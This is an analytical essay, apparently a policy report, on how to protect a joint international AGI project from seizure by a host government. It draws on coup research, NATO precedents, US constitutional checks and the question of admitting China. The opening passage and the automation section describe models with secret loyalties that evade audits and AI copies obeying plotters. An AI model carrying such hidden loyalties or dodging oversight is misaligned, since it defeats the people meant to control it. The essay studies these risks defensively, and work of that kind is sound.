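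Researchers have begun to test audits for secret loyalties. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models deliberately built with narrow loyalties, which can escape auditors who see only a model's behaviour. Forethought reports no trials of its kill switches or split weights, and recommends the encryption only "if technically feasible". Founding governments could test both on an ordinary data centre before the project had a model worth seizing. The host's security service would attempt a takeover while the other members tried to stop the machines and keep the weights locked.

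## Would a multinational staff make a seizure harder?

A host state that seized a joint project would still need people to keep it running. A multinational staff might therefore protect the project, because Dutch or Japanese engineers have little reason to help an American president take the AI for the United States alone. Research on military coups offers some evidence about when people refuse to cooperate.

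### Why people go along with a coup

For *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. About half of the attempts failed. He concludes that a coup is a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority, *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). The better-armed or more popular side can lose if people expect it to lose.

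Most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with the side they took in a coup. They wanted to end up with the winners and keep their soldiers safe. Plotters therefore try to capture the main radio station and announce that they have already won.

The failed Soviet coup of 1991 shows how much expectations matter. The plotters had much more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, according to *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017). But Yeltsin's side convinced people that soldiers were deserting the plotters. The plotters then doubted that their troops would obey and cancelled the attack on parliament.

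Singh also found that coups led by senior officers succeed more often, partly because these officers have the connections to control what others hear. A president seizing a data centre would probably have an even greater advantage, because the order would arrive through the usual channels and most of the staff would expect their colleagues to obey it.

A simple formula shows why nationality might still matter. Let q be the chance, in an employee's view, that the seizure will succeed. If it does, the employee is better off by G for having joined instead of resisting. If it fails, the employee is worse off by L. Joining is worthwhile only if

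q > L/(G + L)

If an American engineer's gain from a successful seizure (G) equals their loss from a failed one (L), joining is worthwhile once success looks more likely than not. A Dutch engineer who expects to be sent home whether the seizure succeeds or fails has a G of about zero, so joining isn't worthwhile even if success is nearly certain. The host could raise G by offering the Dutch engineer a well-paid job and citizenship, but the engineer would have to trust a government that was breaking a treaty at the time.

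### Dividing the armed forces

Rulers who fear a coup often divide the state's armed power among organisations that can check one another, a practice called counterbalancing. A ruler might add a presidential guard or a militarised police force that does not answer to the army's commanders, as the political scientist Erica De Bruin explains in Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*.

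Using data on security forces in 110 countries over fifty years, De Bruin (2021, *6+1 Questions*) found that coups were less likely to succeed against rulers who used counterbalancing, which means keeping extra security forces to check the military. To find out why, she examined 16 attempts, 12 of which failed. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* reports that the plotters' difficulty in coordinating with the extra forces mattered less than those forces' fear that a new regime might disband them, which gave them a reason to resist. Foreign engineers who expected the host country to send them home after a seizure would have a similar reason to resist it.

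But counterbalancing did not deter coup attempts. Creating a new force was associated with a higher risk of an attempt the following year, perhaps because regular soldiers resented it. De Bruin found this link for new militias and intelligence services, but no significant link for presidential guards or militarised police. She also could not rule out that the link arises because rulers create new forces when they already have reason to expect a coup.

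Other studies disagree about how large these effects are, or whether they exist at all. In *Coup-proofing*, Jin attributes this partly to researchers counting different forces. For example, Jonathan Powell found that the number of effective ground forces made no significant difference, while paramilitary forces reduced both coup attempts and their success rate. Applying a figure from this research to a data centre would therefore be a mistake.

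Armed counterweights also make a coup attempt more likely to turn into a civil war. Few coup attempts do, but De Bruin (2016), in *How Coups Escalate to Civil War*, says about 25 per cent of civil wars begin with splits in the security forces after a failed coup. She expects the risk of escalation to be greatest where several independent forces are stationed near the centre of power.

A joint project could copy counterbalancing by posting foreign guards at its American data centres. The guards could resist a seizure, but a shoot-out would then be a battle between allied governments. Unarmed engineers would not create this danger, but they could only refuse to work, warn others or damage the system.

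De Bruin warns that her book covers traditional military coups, mostly in countries where norms against coups are weaker than in the United States. A seizure ordered by an American president would more closely resemble a self-coup, which the book does not cover.

Orbach also doubts Singh's evidence, since seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana. In Japan in 1936, some undecided officers seemed ready to join a revolt until the emperor ordered the army to crush it. Most Japanese soldiers regarded his word as final, so their beliefs mattered a great deal. During the Turkish coup attempt of 2016, rebels captured a major television station, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks.

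These exceptions suggest that a multinational staff might make a seizure harder. Foreign engineers might obey their own governments even if the host looked certain to win, and those governments could contradict the host's claim that everyone had accepted the takeover. But the engineers would have to hear from their governments in time. A project that cut its staff off from outside networks to protect the model weights would also make it easier for the host to control what they knew.

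### Who has to be told?

A plot can fail before it starts if someone reports it. If plotters must approach n people and each has an independent chance r of reporting them, the chance that the plot stays secret is (1 − r)ⁿ. In an illustrative case, each American has a 5 per cent chance of reporting the plot and each foreigner has a 15 per cent chance. The plot then has a 36 per cent chance of staying secret if the plotters approach 20 Americans, but only 12 per cent if they approach ten Americans and ten foreigners.

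A multinational staff no longer protects against a seizure if the plotters can do without the foreigners. A project might recruit half its staff abroad and still have an all-American team looking after the newest model, particularly if American agencies issue the security clearances. The nationality of the people who can copy weights, change the AI's instructions or open the server rooms therefore matters more than that of the staff as a whole.

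Staff also need a safe way to report what they see. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes a channel for technical staff to raise safety concerns anonymously through a representative. It also suggests protecting whistleblowers who reasonably believe that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. Warnings about dangerous AI would go to the project's board, selected officials in the American executive branch and internal monitoring teams.

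In a joint project, a Dutch engineer could also warn the Dutch government of a plot. The treaty would have to make this legal, or the host country might prosecute the engineer for revealing secrets. Regular private contact with home governments would also make spying easier, because engineers could use it to pass on research results.

### National staff in international bodies

Foreign staff are most useful against a seizure if they are loyal to the project or to a government that opposes the seizure. The way the project employs them affects which loyalty is stronger. On secondment, a government lends employees to an international body and expects them back. Seconded staff may depend on that government for their next promotion, and it can usually recall them. Permanent international staff depend less on their home governments, but they might be less willing to warn them of a seizure.

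The United Nations Charter forbids UN staff to take instructions from any government and bars member governments from trying to influence them. But for decades, most Soviet nationals on the UN staff were on temporary secondment from their government, so their careers depended on Moscow.

The United States also put pressure on its citizens at the UN, whose headquarters it hosts. In 1952 the secretary-general, Trygve Lie, began dismissing Americans who had refused to answer a Senate subcommittee's questions about communism. A US executive order of January 1953 then set up loyalty investigations of Americans working at the UN. Later that year, the UN's administrative tribunal awarded compensation to eleven of the dismissed employees. A country that hosted an AGI project and issued its security clearances could similarly remove its own most independent-minded citizens from the staff before it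 attempted anything illegal.

National loyalty can also influence staff without instructions or threats, as Clark and Dolan suspect it does at the World Bank. Engineers who shared the host's views might assume that the emergency it claimed was real and help it carry out a seizure.

### A warship with a mixed crew

In the early 1960s, the United States proposed a Multilateral Force for NATO, a fleet of ships armed with nuclear missiles and each crewed by sailors from several member countries. The mixed crews were meant to stop any one country from seizing a ship and its missiles. The US government intended to keep a veto over firing them.

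The US Navy tested a multinational crew on an American destroyer, the USS *Claude V. Ricketts*, from mid-1964 to the end of 1965. About half the crew were American, and the rest came from West Germany, Italy, Greece, Britain, the Netherlands and Turkey. The Navy considered the trial a success, so sailors from different navies could evidently run a complicated warship together.

The trial is much weaker evidence on whether a mixed crew could have stopped a seizure, because the ship belonged to the US Navy and had an American captain, and nobody ordered the American half of the crew to take it from the others. The allies never built the fleet, largely because their governments were divided over it. The engineers on an AGI project could likewise work well together while their governments cannot agree on who commands them.

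### German crews and the war in Libya

NATO did later create a permanent multinational unit. It flies AWACS aircraft, which use radar to track other aircraft and help direct them. The alliance owns the planes, and their crews come from many member countries. Their main base is at Geilenkirchen in Germany, and in 2011 Germans made up roughly a third of the crews.

In March 2011 Germany abstained when the UN Security Council authorised military action in Libya. It then withdrew its crew members from AWACS flights over the Mediterranean. Although Germany hosted the AWACS base, its withdrawal did not stop the flights, which continued with crews from other countries. Germany also agreed to send AWACS crews to Afghanistan, which relieved its allies there and made it easier for them to replace the German crews over the Mediterranean.

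In 2003, the German government kept its crews on AWACS aircraft patrolling over Turkey before and during the Iraq war. The government made that decision without asking parliament, and it was not left to individual crew members. Germany's constitutional court ruled in 2008 that parliament should have approved the mission. National crews can therefore bring a country's legal checks into a joint operation, but this ruling came too late to affect the flights.

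The AWACS case differs from a seizure because most allies supported the Libya operation. If the United States seized a joint AGI project, all the other members might withdraw their staff at once. That would do more damage than losing the German staff did, unless Americans could quickly take over the work.

A project could limit the harm one unreasonable member can do by requiring staff from at least three countries for certain actions and training enough people that no single government is essential. It could then continue if one government recalled its staff, but the host would still need foreign staff to take those actions within the rules. If every nationality instead had someone in an irreplaceable post, any government could halt the project by recalling that person, much as any founder could with a kill switch.

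### When AI does the work

All this protection depends on the project needing people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that Claude models had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. In September Anthropic said Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind the figure. OpenAI said the same month that it had an "automated research intern", although people still set its research priorities and had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. These figures come from the developers, who benefit from appearing to make fast progress.

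The figures do not show that a host could already dismiss its foreign researchers, because writing most of the code is different from choosing what to build or noticing that an experiment has gone wrong. But a host that waited would probably need fewer people each month.

Suppose foreigners make up a third of the researchers. If people do all the work, the project loses a third of its labour when the foreigners leave. If AI does 90 per cent of the work, the project loses about 3 per cent. The loss would be larger if the remaining human tasks held up everything else, so a few foreign experts might keep a lot of influence for a while. But the host would have a strong incentive to automate those tasks first.

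Automation also makes a plot easier to keep secret. In the earlier example, the plotters had to approach ten Americans and ten foreigners, and had a 12 per cent chance of not being reported. If AI meant they had to approach only two of each, the chance would rise to about 65 per cent, even though the staff would still be half foreign.

AI could in principle refuse as well, but a thousand copies of one model would not decide independently, as a thousand engineers would. If the model accepts an order as legitimate, or is secretly loyal to the plotters, nearly all the copies will probably obey. Singh's plotters have to worry about what each officer expects the others to do, whereas someone who controls the model's instructions can determine what all the copies do.

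Research happens on computers, so AI may take it over before physical jobs such as guarding a gate, repairing a cooling system or replacing a broken chip. Foreign members would probably supply many of the researchers, while the host would supply most of the guards and local technicians. Automation could therefore remove the foreign staff's influence first and leave the host's citizens in the jobs that still required people.

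Founders could respond by reserving certain decisions for people. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes that the board set limits on what AI systems may do in research, with closer oversight as the systems speed that research up. A joint project could also require approval from staff of several nationalities before anyone copies the newest weights or gives the AI wider permissions. The machines would have to enforce this rule, as with the proposal to split the key to the weights, because guards who answered to the host could otherwise ignore it. The rule would also slow the project down, and its members would face the most pressure to drop it during an intelligence explosion, when they would need it most.

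## Are constitutional checks stronger than oversight by member states?

If AI does most of a project's work, staff can no longer stop an abuse by refusing to help, so outsiders would need the authority to intervene. For a national project, those outsiders are mainly the country's legislators, judges and voters. A joint project would also answer to other governments, though they may have much less power to compel it than domestic institutions do.

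### What each check can compel

The table takes the United States as its example of a national project.

| Project | Check | What it can compel | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| National | Congress | Testimony, documents and obedience to new laws | The president can veto a law, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers |
| National | Budget | An end to federal spending on the project | A company can use private money |
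| National | Courts | An end to an unlawful order, or the return of seized property | Someone entitled to sue has to find out first |
| National | Elections | A change of president or of the majority in Congress | Voters may have to wait two or four years |
| National | Press | Nothing directly, but exposure can prompt others to act | Secrecy laws deter sources |
| National | States | Compliance with state laws on land, electricity and companies | Federal law can override state law |
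| Joint | Member governments | Whatever their votes can pass or block | One member may hold most of the votes |
| Joint | Their parliaments | Explanations from their own ministers | They can't summon the project's director |
| Joint | Funding | Delays and cuts | The project may earn its own income |
| Joint | Withdrawal | The loss of a member's staff, money and chips | It hurts only while the project needs them |

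Domestic checks can generally compel more than oversight by member states can. A congressional committee can subpoena the head of an American project, whereas the Dutch parliament could only question the Dutch minister on a joint project's board. Member states can also withhold money, but that does not always work. In 2011 the United States stopped paying its dues to UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, because UNESCO had admitted Palestine. The agency lost about a fifth of its budget, but its members did not reverse the admission.

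### Penalties and prior consent

In *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005), Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane define accountability as the right of some people to hold others to a standard, judge them by it and penalise them if they fall short. They identify seven types. Superiors can dismiss subordinates (hierarchical), states can oversee an organisation they belong to (supervisory), funders can withhold money (fiscal) and courts can enforce rules (legal). Customers and investors can leave (market), similar organisations can judge one another's work (peer), and anyone can damage an institution's reputation (public reputational).

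A national project would be strongest on hierarchical and legal accountability, while a joint project would be strongest on supervisory accountability. If either held a monopoly, it would have little market or peer accountability, but competing projects would keep both.

Most of these penalties come after the abuse. Grant and Keohane distinguish them from checks and balances, which require several institutions to agree before anyone can act. Dismissal may be enough when a minister wastes a budget, but a president who has used AGI to gain lasting control may be impossible to punish later. Prior consent therefore matters much more with AGI than in ordinary politics.

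A joint project could check AI deployments better than the US Constitution does. If six of nine founders must approve a deployment, no government can go ahead alone, whereas Congress does not have to approve each new use of AI by the executive branch. In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) proposes requiring congressional approval before the government deploys advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse.

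Grant and Keohane also think critics misunderstand bodies such as the World Bank. These organisations are accountable, but mostly to powerful states, which may not answer to the people affected. In MacAskill's plan, the project would answer to the US government on every ordinary decision, so oversight of those decisions would be only as good as Americans' oversight of their own government.

### Can an international body be democratic?

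The political scientist Robert Dahl (1999) doubted that international organisations can be democratic in *Can International Organizations Be Democratic?* By democracy he meant popular control over what a government does, and basic rights. The larger a political system is, the less influence each citizen has and the more citizens must delegate. Dahl argued that voters struggle to control foreign policy even in established democracies, because the issues are remote and officials know far more about them. An international organisation is more remote still. He expected officials and political leaders to run such bodies by bargaining with one another, and thought that supporters should count the loss of democracy as a disadvantage.

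Keohane, Stephen Macedo and Andrew Moravcsik (2009) reply in *Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism* that international bodies can improve democracy at home by restraining powerful special interests, protecting minorities and giving the public better information. A joint AGI project might do this if, for example, its inspectors told every member's parliament about a dangerous training run that one government wanted to keep secret.

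Their reply works only if the project shares such information. Dahl's doubts would apply strongly to nine ministers who met in secret. But his doubts also apply to a secret national project, because voters can't control a programme they have never heard of.

### How Congress oversaw the bomb

The US government spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project. The first money came from funds at the president's disposal, and the War Department then hid the project in general army budget lines. By early 1944 the sums were too large to hide without help from congressional leaders. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, and two colleagues briefed three House leaders in February, and he and other officials briefed Senate leaders in June. These leaders got the money through Congress without telling other members what it was for.

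Other members of Congress who asked questions learned little. In 1943 a Senate committee under Harry Truman began investigating a huge plant in Washington State, and Stimson persuaded Truman to drop the matter. Truman got a full briefing only in April 1945, nearly two weeks after becoming president.

An AGI project's spending would be harder to hide than the Manhattan Project's. The Manhattan Project cost $2 billion, less than 1 per cent of federal spending during the war, while a $300 billion data centre would cost roughly 4 per cent of what the government now spends in a year. But it would be easier to hide what the computers were doing, so Congress could know what every building cost without knowing that an intelligence explosion had begun.

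Congress gained far more control after the war. The 1946 law that restricted nuclear sharing with Britain also created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber. The civilian agency in charge of the programme had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", so members did not need to know what to ask for. The committee handled atomic legislation for both chambers and later authorised the agency's spending. In *Government of the Atom* (1963), Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal call it probably the most powerful committee in the history of Congress.

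The committee could change how the military guarded its weapons. Late in 1960 some members toured NATO bases in Europe and found American nuclear bombs loaded on allied aircraft, in one case guarded by a single young American soldier. The committee pressed for electronic locks, and in June 1962 President Kennedy ordered them for nuclear weapons in Europe. The kill switches and encrypted weights that Forethought proposes would serve a similar purpose.

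But the committee also wanted the nuclear programme to grow. Its leaders pushed for the hydrogen bomb and promoted nuclear power, and critics accused it of protecting the industry it was supposed to oversee. Congress abolished it in 1977. A committee on AGI could become just as attached to its project, especially if nobody else in Congress could see the evidence. Congress set up the atomic committee a year after the bombing of Hiroshima, but an AGI committee would have to exist before an intelligence explosion began.

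### The steel seizure case

In April 1952, during the Korean War, Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued. On 2 June, 55 days after the seizure, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that Truman had no authority to take the mills. He disagreed but gave them back the same day.

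Later courts have relied on a test from Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will. Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes in 1947 and decided against it, so Truman's case was weak.

Members of a joint project would therefore have good reason to want an American statute as well as a treaty. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that some treaty promises do not bind American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out. If a statute forbade seizing the project's data centres, a president who took them would be in the weakest of Jackson's positions, and the project's contractor could sue.

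A ruling might still come too late. In 1952 the companies knew immediately that the government had taken their mills, and holding them did not make the government more powerful every week. At Forethought's illustrative 100,000-fold pace, a project's effective computing power would grow nearly sixfold in 55 days. The judges also relied on Truman to obey. If AI had replaced the officials who carry out court orders, a president might find it much easier to ignore a ruling.

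### The American checks in 2026

#### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Congress has passed no law that broadly regulates AI, so the main federal arrangements come from the president. On 29 September, Trump met AI executives and said that the leaders of several companies had signed a voluntary accord that includes internal and external reviews of their work (KUNR, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, 2026). The reviews may uncover problems, but the government could not take a company to court for breaking such an accord.

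On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which will coordinate federal policy on AI. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a senior Pentagon technology official and the head of the government's personnel office. The Force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to recommend what part the government should play in overseeing AI. According to Trump's statement, reproduced in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), it reports to "the President of the United States (ME!)" and his chief of staff. This is hierarchical accountability in Grant and Keohane's terms. It could help a president control the AI companies, but it places no check on the president.

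#### The new Congress

On 3 November 2026, US voters gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress. CityNews' *Democrats win U.S. Senate, ending Republican dominance* (2026) describes the outgoing Republican Congress as a "rubber stamp" for much of Trump's agenda. In an Associated Press poll, about seven in ten voters said Congress was not doing enough to check the president (Broadband Breakfast, *Voters Give Democrats Control of Congress in Rebuke to Trump*, 2026).

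Franzen (2026) points out in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that the new majority will be able to open investigations, bargain over spending and block the president's nominees. CityNews names Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary who blacklisted Anthropic, as a possible target. Such investigations can force officials to explain their orders but can't cancel them. A House committee had already questioned the official responsible for the Fable 5 order, for instance.

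Passing new laws will be harder because Trump has promised to use his veto, and Democrats, despite gaining at least seven Senate seats, are well short of the 67 votes needed to override it. Congress could refuse to fund a government AGI project, but it would have much less control over one that a company had already paid for.

#### Two courts and one company

The courts have ruled both for and against federal pressure on AI companies. The Pentagon wanted "all lawful use" of Claude, but Anthropic would not allow its use for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk under two separate statutes, and Anthropic challenged both labels.

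A California judge temporarily blocked the government on 26 March, 27 days after it announced its plans. In August, the same court found unlawful retaliation but struck down only one of the labels. The statute behind that label covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other label by two votes to one. The statute in that case covers any person who may "manipulate" a product the government buys. The majority did not doubt that Anthropic had good intentions, but held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their Pentagon work. Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that officials could now use the label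 against any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions they disliked.

Seventeen former security officials have asked the full court to reconsider. They point out that Hegseth announced the decision four days before he made the formal finding meant to justify it (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has overturned three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

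Anthropic's partial victory did not get Claude back into the Pentagon, because the government needed to win under only one of the two statutes it had used. If it had an independent 50 per cent chance of winning under each, it had a 75 per cent chance of winning under at least one. The Pentagon could also use the D.C. Circuit's reasoning against a joint project. If the project's members trained an AI to refuse orders that served only one country, the Pentagon could call that manipulation too.

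### AI and the president's control of the government

Presidents also face a practical limit, because they can't supervise nearly three million federal employees. Officials can delay an order, misread it or not know what the president wants. Rozenshtein (2025) argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that AI could remove this limit. Engineers could train a model on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts, and agencies could then use it to check every memo against the president's wishes. The model could even predict what the president would think about a wetlands permit or a rule on organic labels. The White House would review a sample of the model's decisions and correct any mistakes.

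Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked on national security at the Justice Department, describes four other ways AI could strengthen a president. AI-enabled attacks could justify permanent emergency powers. Automated surveillance could let the government punish every minor offence, and personalised messages could drown out critics. Military AI could act too fast and too secretly for anyone to oversee. In one of his scenarios, an American system detects a foreign cyberattack and disables military networks abroad within three minutes. Congressional leaders learn about it from the news later that day.

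None of this requires AGI. Rozenshtein told the newsletter Executive Functions that he was thinking of AI in the next three to five years. His evidence that this has begun is fairly thin. The Trump administration used a language model to sort federal employees' replies to an email about leaving their jobs, which is far less than using a model of the president to run every agency. Rozenshtein also acknowledges that courts have sometimes stopped presidents in emergencies, as in *Youngstown*.

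He suggests that emergency declarations should expire after 30 or 60 days unless renewed, that an independent inspector should examine the government's AI, and that developers should build systems that follow the law. But a president could veto the first two proposals. The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes the third harder to carry out, because the Pentagon could blacklist a supplier whose AI refused an order that the supplier considered illegal.

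If Rozenshtein is right, oversight by other governments becomes more valuable. A model of the president's wishes might make every American agency follow them, but a Dutch minister could still vote against the president. Foreign governments would be one of the few checks that did not weaken as the president's control at home grew, provided that their votes affected decisions.

A Chinese national project would have far weaker domestic checks from the start. The Communist Party controls the courts, and voters can't replace the national leadership in competitive elections. In 2018 the legislature voted 2,958 to two to abolish presidential term limits. Rivals within the party might restrain a leader, but citizens could not force them to.

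### Who is protected?

A constitution mainly protects the people who live under it. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020), the US Supreme Court said that foreign citizens outside American territory have no rights under the US Constitution. The Court has made exceptions for places the United States controls, such as Guantánamo Bay, but someone in Lagos harmed by an American AGI project would have no vote and probably no constitutional claim. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic also defended a limit on surveillance that covered only Americans, although its limit on autonomous weapons would protect foreigners too.

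A joint project with MacAskill's nine founding countries would still leave out most of humanity. Citizens of the eight smaller founders would gain some influence over the project through their governments, but they might be unable to sue it, because international organisations usually have immunity from lawsuits. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and the epidemic killed about 10,000 people. In 2016 an American appeals court ruled that the victims could not sue the UN. If a treaty gave an AGI project the same immunity, courts would have less power over it than over a national project.

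The founders could provide another way to complain. In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights heard the case of two men who had worked for the European Space Agency through outside firms and wanted to sue it in Germany. The judges accepted the agency's immunity partly because the men could have taken their claim to its own appeals board.

The World Bank goes further and hears complaints from outsiders. Since 1993, people who believe one of its projects has harmed them have been able to ask an Inspection Panel to investigate, whatever their nationality. The panel can't order the Bank to stop a project or pay compensation. A similar panel for a joint AGI project would need the power to suspend a deployment, and the project's founders would have to give that power to people they did not control.

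### More checks, or a way around them?

Joining an international project can weaken a parliament's control over its government. Moravcsik (1994), in *Why the European Community Strengthens the State*, argues that ministers gain power at home when they negotiate abroad. They control the agenda and the information, and then present their parliament with a finished agreement that is hard to change.

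A president might treat a vote by an AGI project's board as a substitute for the consent of Congress. Truman did something similar in June 1950, when he sent troops to Korea without asking Congress to authorise the war and cited UN Security Council resolutions instead.

International secrecy can also keep information from legislators. After 2013 a committee of the German parliament investigated how German intelligence had helped the United States to spy. The committee asked for a list of American search terms, such as phone numbers and email addresses, but Germany's constitutional court ruled in 2016 that the government could withhold the list because releasing it without American consent might damage cooperation between the two countries. Every government in a joint AGI project could give its own parliament the same reason for withholding information.

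A treaty can add checks as well. The US Senate would have to approve it by a two-thirds vote, unless the president could use a less formal agreement instead. Other members' parliaments could set conditions for approving it, as the European Parliament did when it rejected the first agreement on sharing SWIFT's banking data.

The balance depends on how much domestic oversight the project displaces. Let d be the chance that domestic checks stop an abuse in time and m the chance that other members do. If the two are independent, the abuse goes ahead with probability

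(1 − d)(1 − m)

Suppose domestic checks would stop 60 per cent of abuses in a national project, so 40 per cent go ahead. If domestic checks work equally well in a joint project and other members stop 30 per cent of the remaining abuses, 28 per cent go ahead. But if shared secrecy weakens domestic checks so that they stop only 40 per cent, 42 per cent of abuses go ahead, slightly more than in the national project.

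The founders could limit that loss by borrowing the rule that made the atomic committee so powerful. The treaty could require the project to keep a committee of legislators from every member country fully and currently informed. A Dutch legislator might then learn from an American colleague what the Dutch minister had left out.

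## Should authoritarian states share control?

A committee of legislators from every member country would be a useful check only if the legislators could criticise their own governments. China's legislators can't safely do that, so admitting China would weaken the check. But if China were left out, its companies are close enough to the frontier to keep building advanced AI outside the project.

### What could members share?

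A joint project could give a member some things and withhold others. The table uses China as the example.

| What members share | What China could do with it | Main danger for the others |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Help to pass or defeat proposals | China could help one member outvote the rest |
| A veto | Block a decision alone | Deadlock, or concessions to avoid it |
| Staff posts | See how the project works and influence it | Spying |
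| Inspection rights | Check that the project keeps its promises | Inspectors could learn secrets |
| Model access | Use the AI within the project's limits | Use in surveillance or cyberattacks |
| Profits | Spend them as it likes | They could pay for a rival project |
| Model weights | Run and alter the AI without permission | Nobody could take the weights back |

Most of the disagreement is about whether authoritarian states should get votes and copies of the model weights. MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" plan would already give China model access and some profits if it kept to the treaty's training limit. The project could stop both if China broke the terms, but it could not recover a copy of the weights.

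MacAskill would not make China a founder, but he would encourage it to join later and buy equity. Under Forethought's draft treaty, keeping out a willing investor that accepts the rules takes a two-thirds vote. Suppose China bought all 23 per cent of the equity set aside for later buyers, and countries in good standing had no votes. There would be 90 votes, and a major decision would need 60. If the smaller founders held equal shares, the United States and any five of them would have just over 61, enough to pass it without China.

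If six of the nine founders also had to agree, as the plan's summary says, China's votes could never change the result. No proposal could pass without the United States, and any proposal backed by the United States and enough other founders would pass without China. China would own almost a quarter of the project but have a Banzhaf index of zero.

The draft treaty omits the founders' rule. Without that rule, China would have an index of 21 per cent, compared with 44 for the United States and about 4 for each smaller founder. China still could not block anything alone, but it and the United States would together have 75 votes, enough to pass a major decision even if all eight American allies opposed it. Admitting China under this draft could therefore weaken the other democracies more than it restrained the United States.

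### The case for keeping them out

Forethought's main practical argument is that the United States would refuse a worldwide project because it would have to give up too much power. Insisting on one might therefore leave the United States to build AGI alone. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation", which suggests that his administration would refuse.

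Forethought also fears deadlock like that in the UN Security Council, where any of five permanent members can veto a resolution. If five members with vetoes each independently supported 90 per cent of useful proposals, 59 per cent would pass. If one member supported only half and the others still supported 90 per cent, 33 per cent would pass.

The harm from a deadlock depends on what the project may do without its members' agreement. A deadlock prevents a training run if the project needs permission to start, but lets it continue if the project may train until members order it to stop. Requiring permission is safer when the main danger is the project's own AI, but a rival outside the project would keep working during the deadlock.

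MacAskill also expects democracies to reflect more on moral questions than authoritarian states do, and to be more willing to compromise. This is plausible, since citizens who can criticise a policy may expose its mistakes, but less so if the project keeps its decisions secret from them.

Chinese staff would also create a security problem. China's 2017 intelligence law requires citizens and organisations to support the state's intelligence work, so an engineer might have no lawful way to refuse if Beijing asked for secrets. Democracies spy on their partners too, but their citizens usually have more freedom to refuse to help.

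#### Do people want strong leaders?

Forethought argues that a global democracy might be more likely to turn authoritarian. It says that 64 per cent of people in a survey of 24 countries thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join an AGI project.

Neither figure appears in that form in the original survey, which Pew conducted in 2023. Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024) reports a median of 31 per cent across all 24 countries, with a range from 8 per cent in Sweden to 85 per cent in India. It does not include the 64 per cent figure.

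Forethought may have averaged the results by population, though it does not explain its method. Pew Research Center's *Representative Democracy Remains a Popular Ideal* (2024) gives each country's support for a strong leader who can ignore parliament and the courts. Weighted by population, that support averages about 48 per cent across all 24 countries and 26 per cent across the eight likely members listed in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*. Both averages would be higher if they included people who favour military rule but not a strong leader. Adding those people in India and Indonesia alone raises the first average to more than 57 per cent, so 64 and 31 per cent are both plausible as weighted averages.

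Most of the difference comes from India, which has about 42 per cent of the combined population of the surveyed countries. Without India, average support for a strong leader is about 34 per cent, not far above the likely members' 26 per cent. Support among the likely members ranges from 12 per cent in the Netherlands to 35 per cent in South Korea.

The survey is therefore weak evidence for excluding authoritarian states. It did not cover China or Russia. It also measured what citizens want, but a Chinese delegate would follow the instructions of a government that citizens cannot vote out. The survey is more relevant to a worldwide body elected by popular vote, which few people are proposing.

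### The case for letting them in

If China were left out, it would still have reason to race and to steal model weights. Forethought accepts that excluded countries might also cut corners on safety or attack data centres. Including China would reduce these dangers only if it expected to gain more from the project than from working alone.

A wider membership might also be more legitimate. Adding China to the nine founding countries in MacAskill's proposal would raise the share of humanity whose governments belong to the project from about 9 to 26 per cent. This may help less if legitimacy comes from the consent of the people rather than of their governments, since a Chinese dissident, for example, might not feel any better represented.

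The strongest argument for giving China a share of control is that it would have every reason to resist an American attempt to take over the project, while the other Five Eyes countries might go along with one. In the earlier illustrative model, where those allies always vote with the United States, a would-be dictator in Washington had about a 12 per cent chance of capturing the project through votes. If China also had a veto and would agree to only one such attempt in ten, the chance would fall to about 1 per cent.

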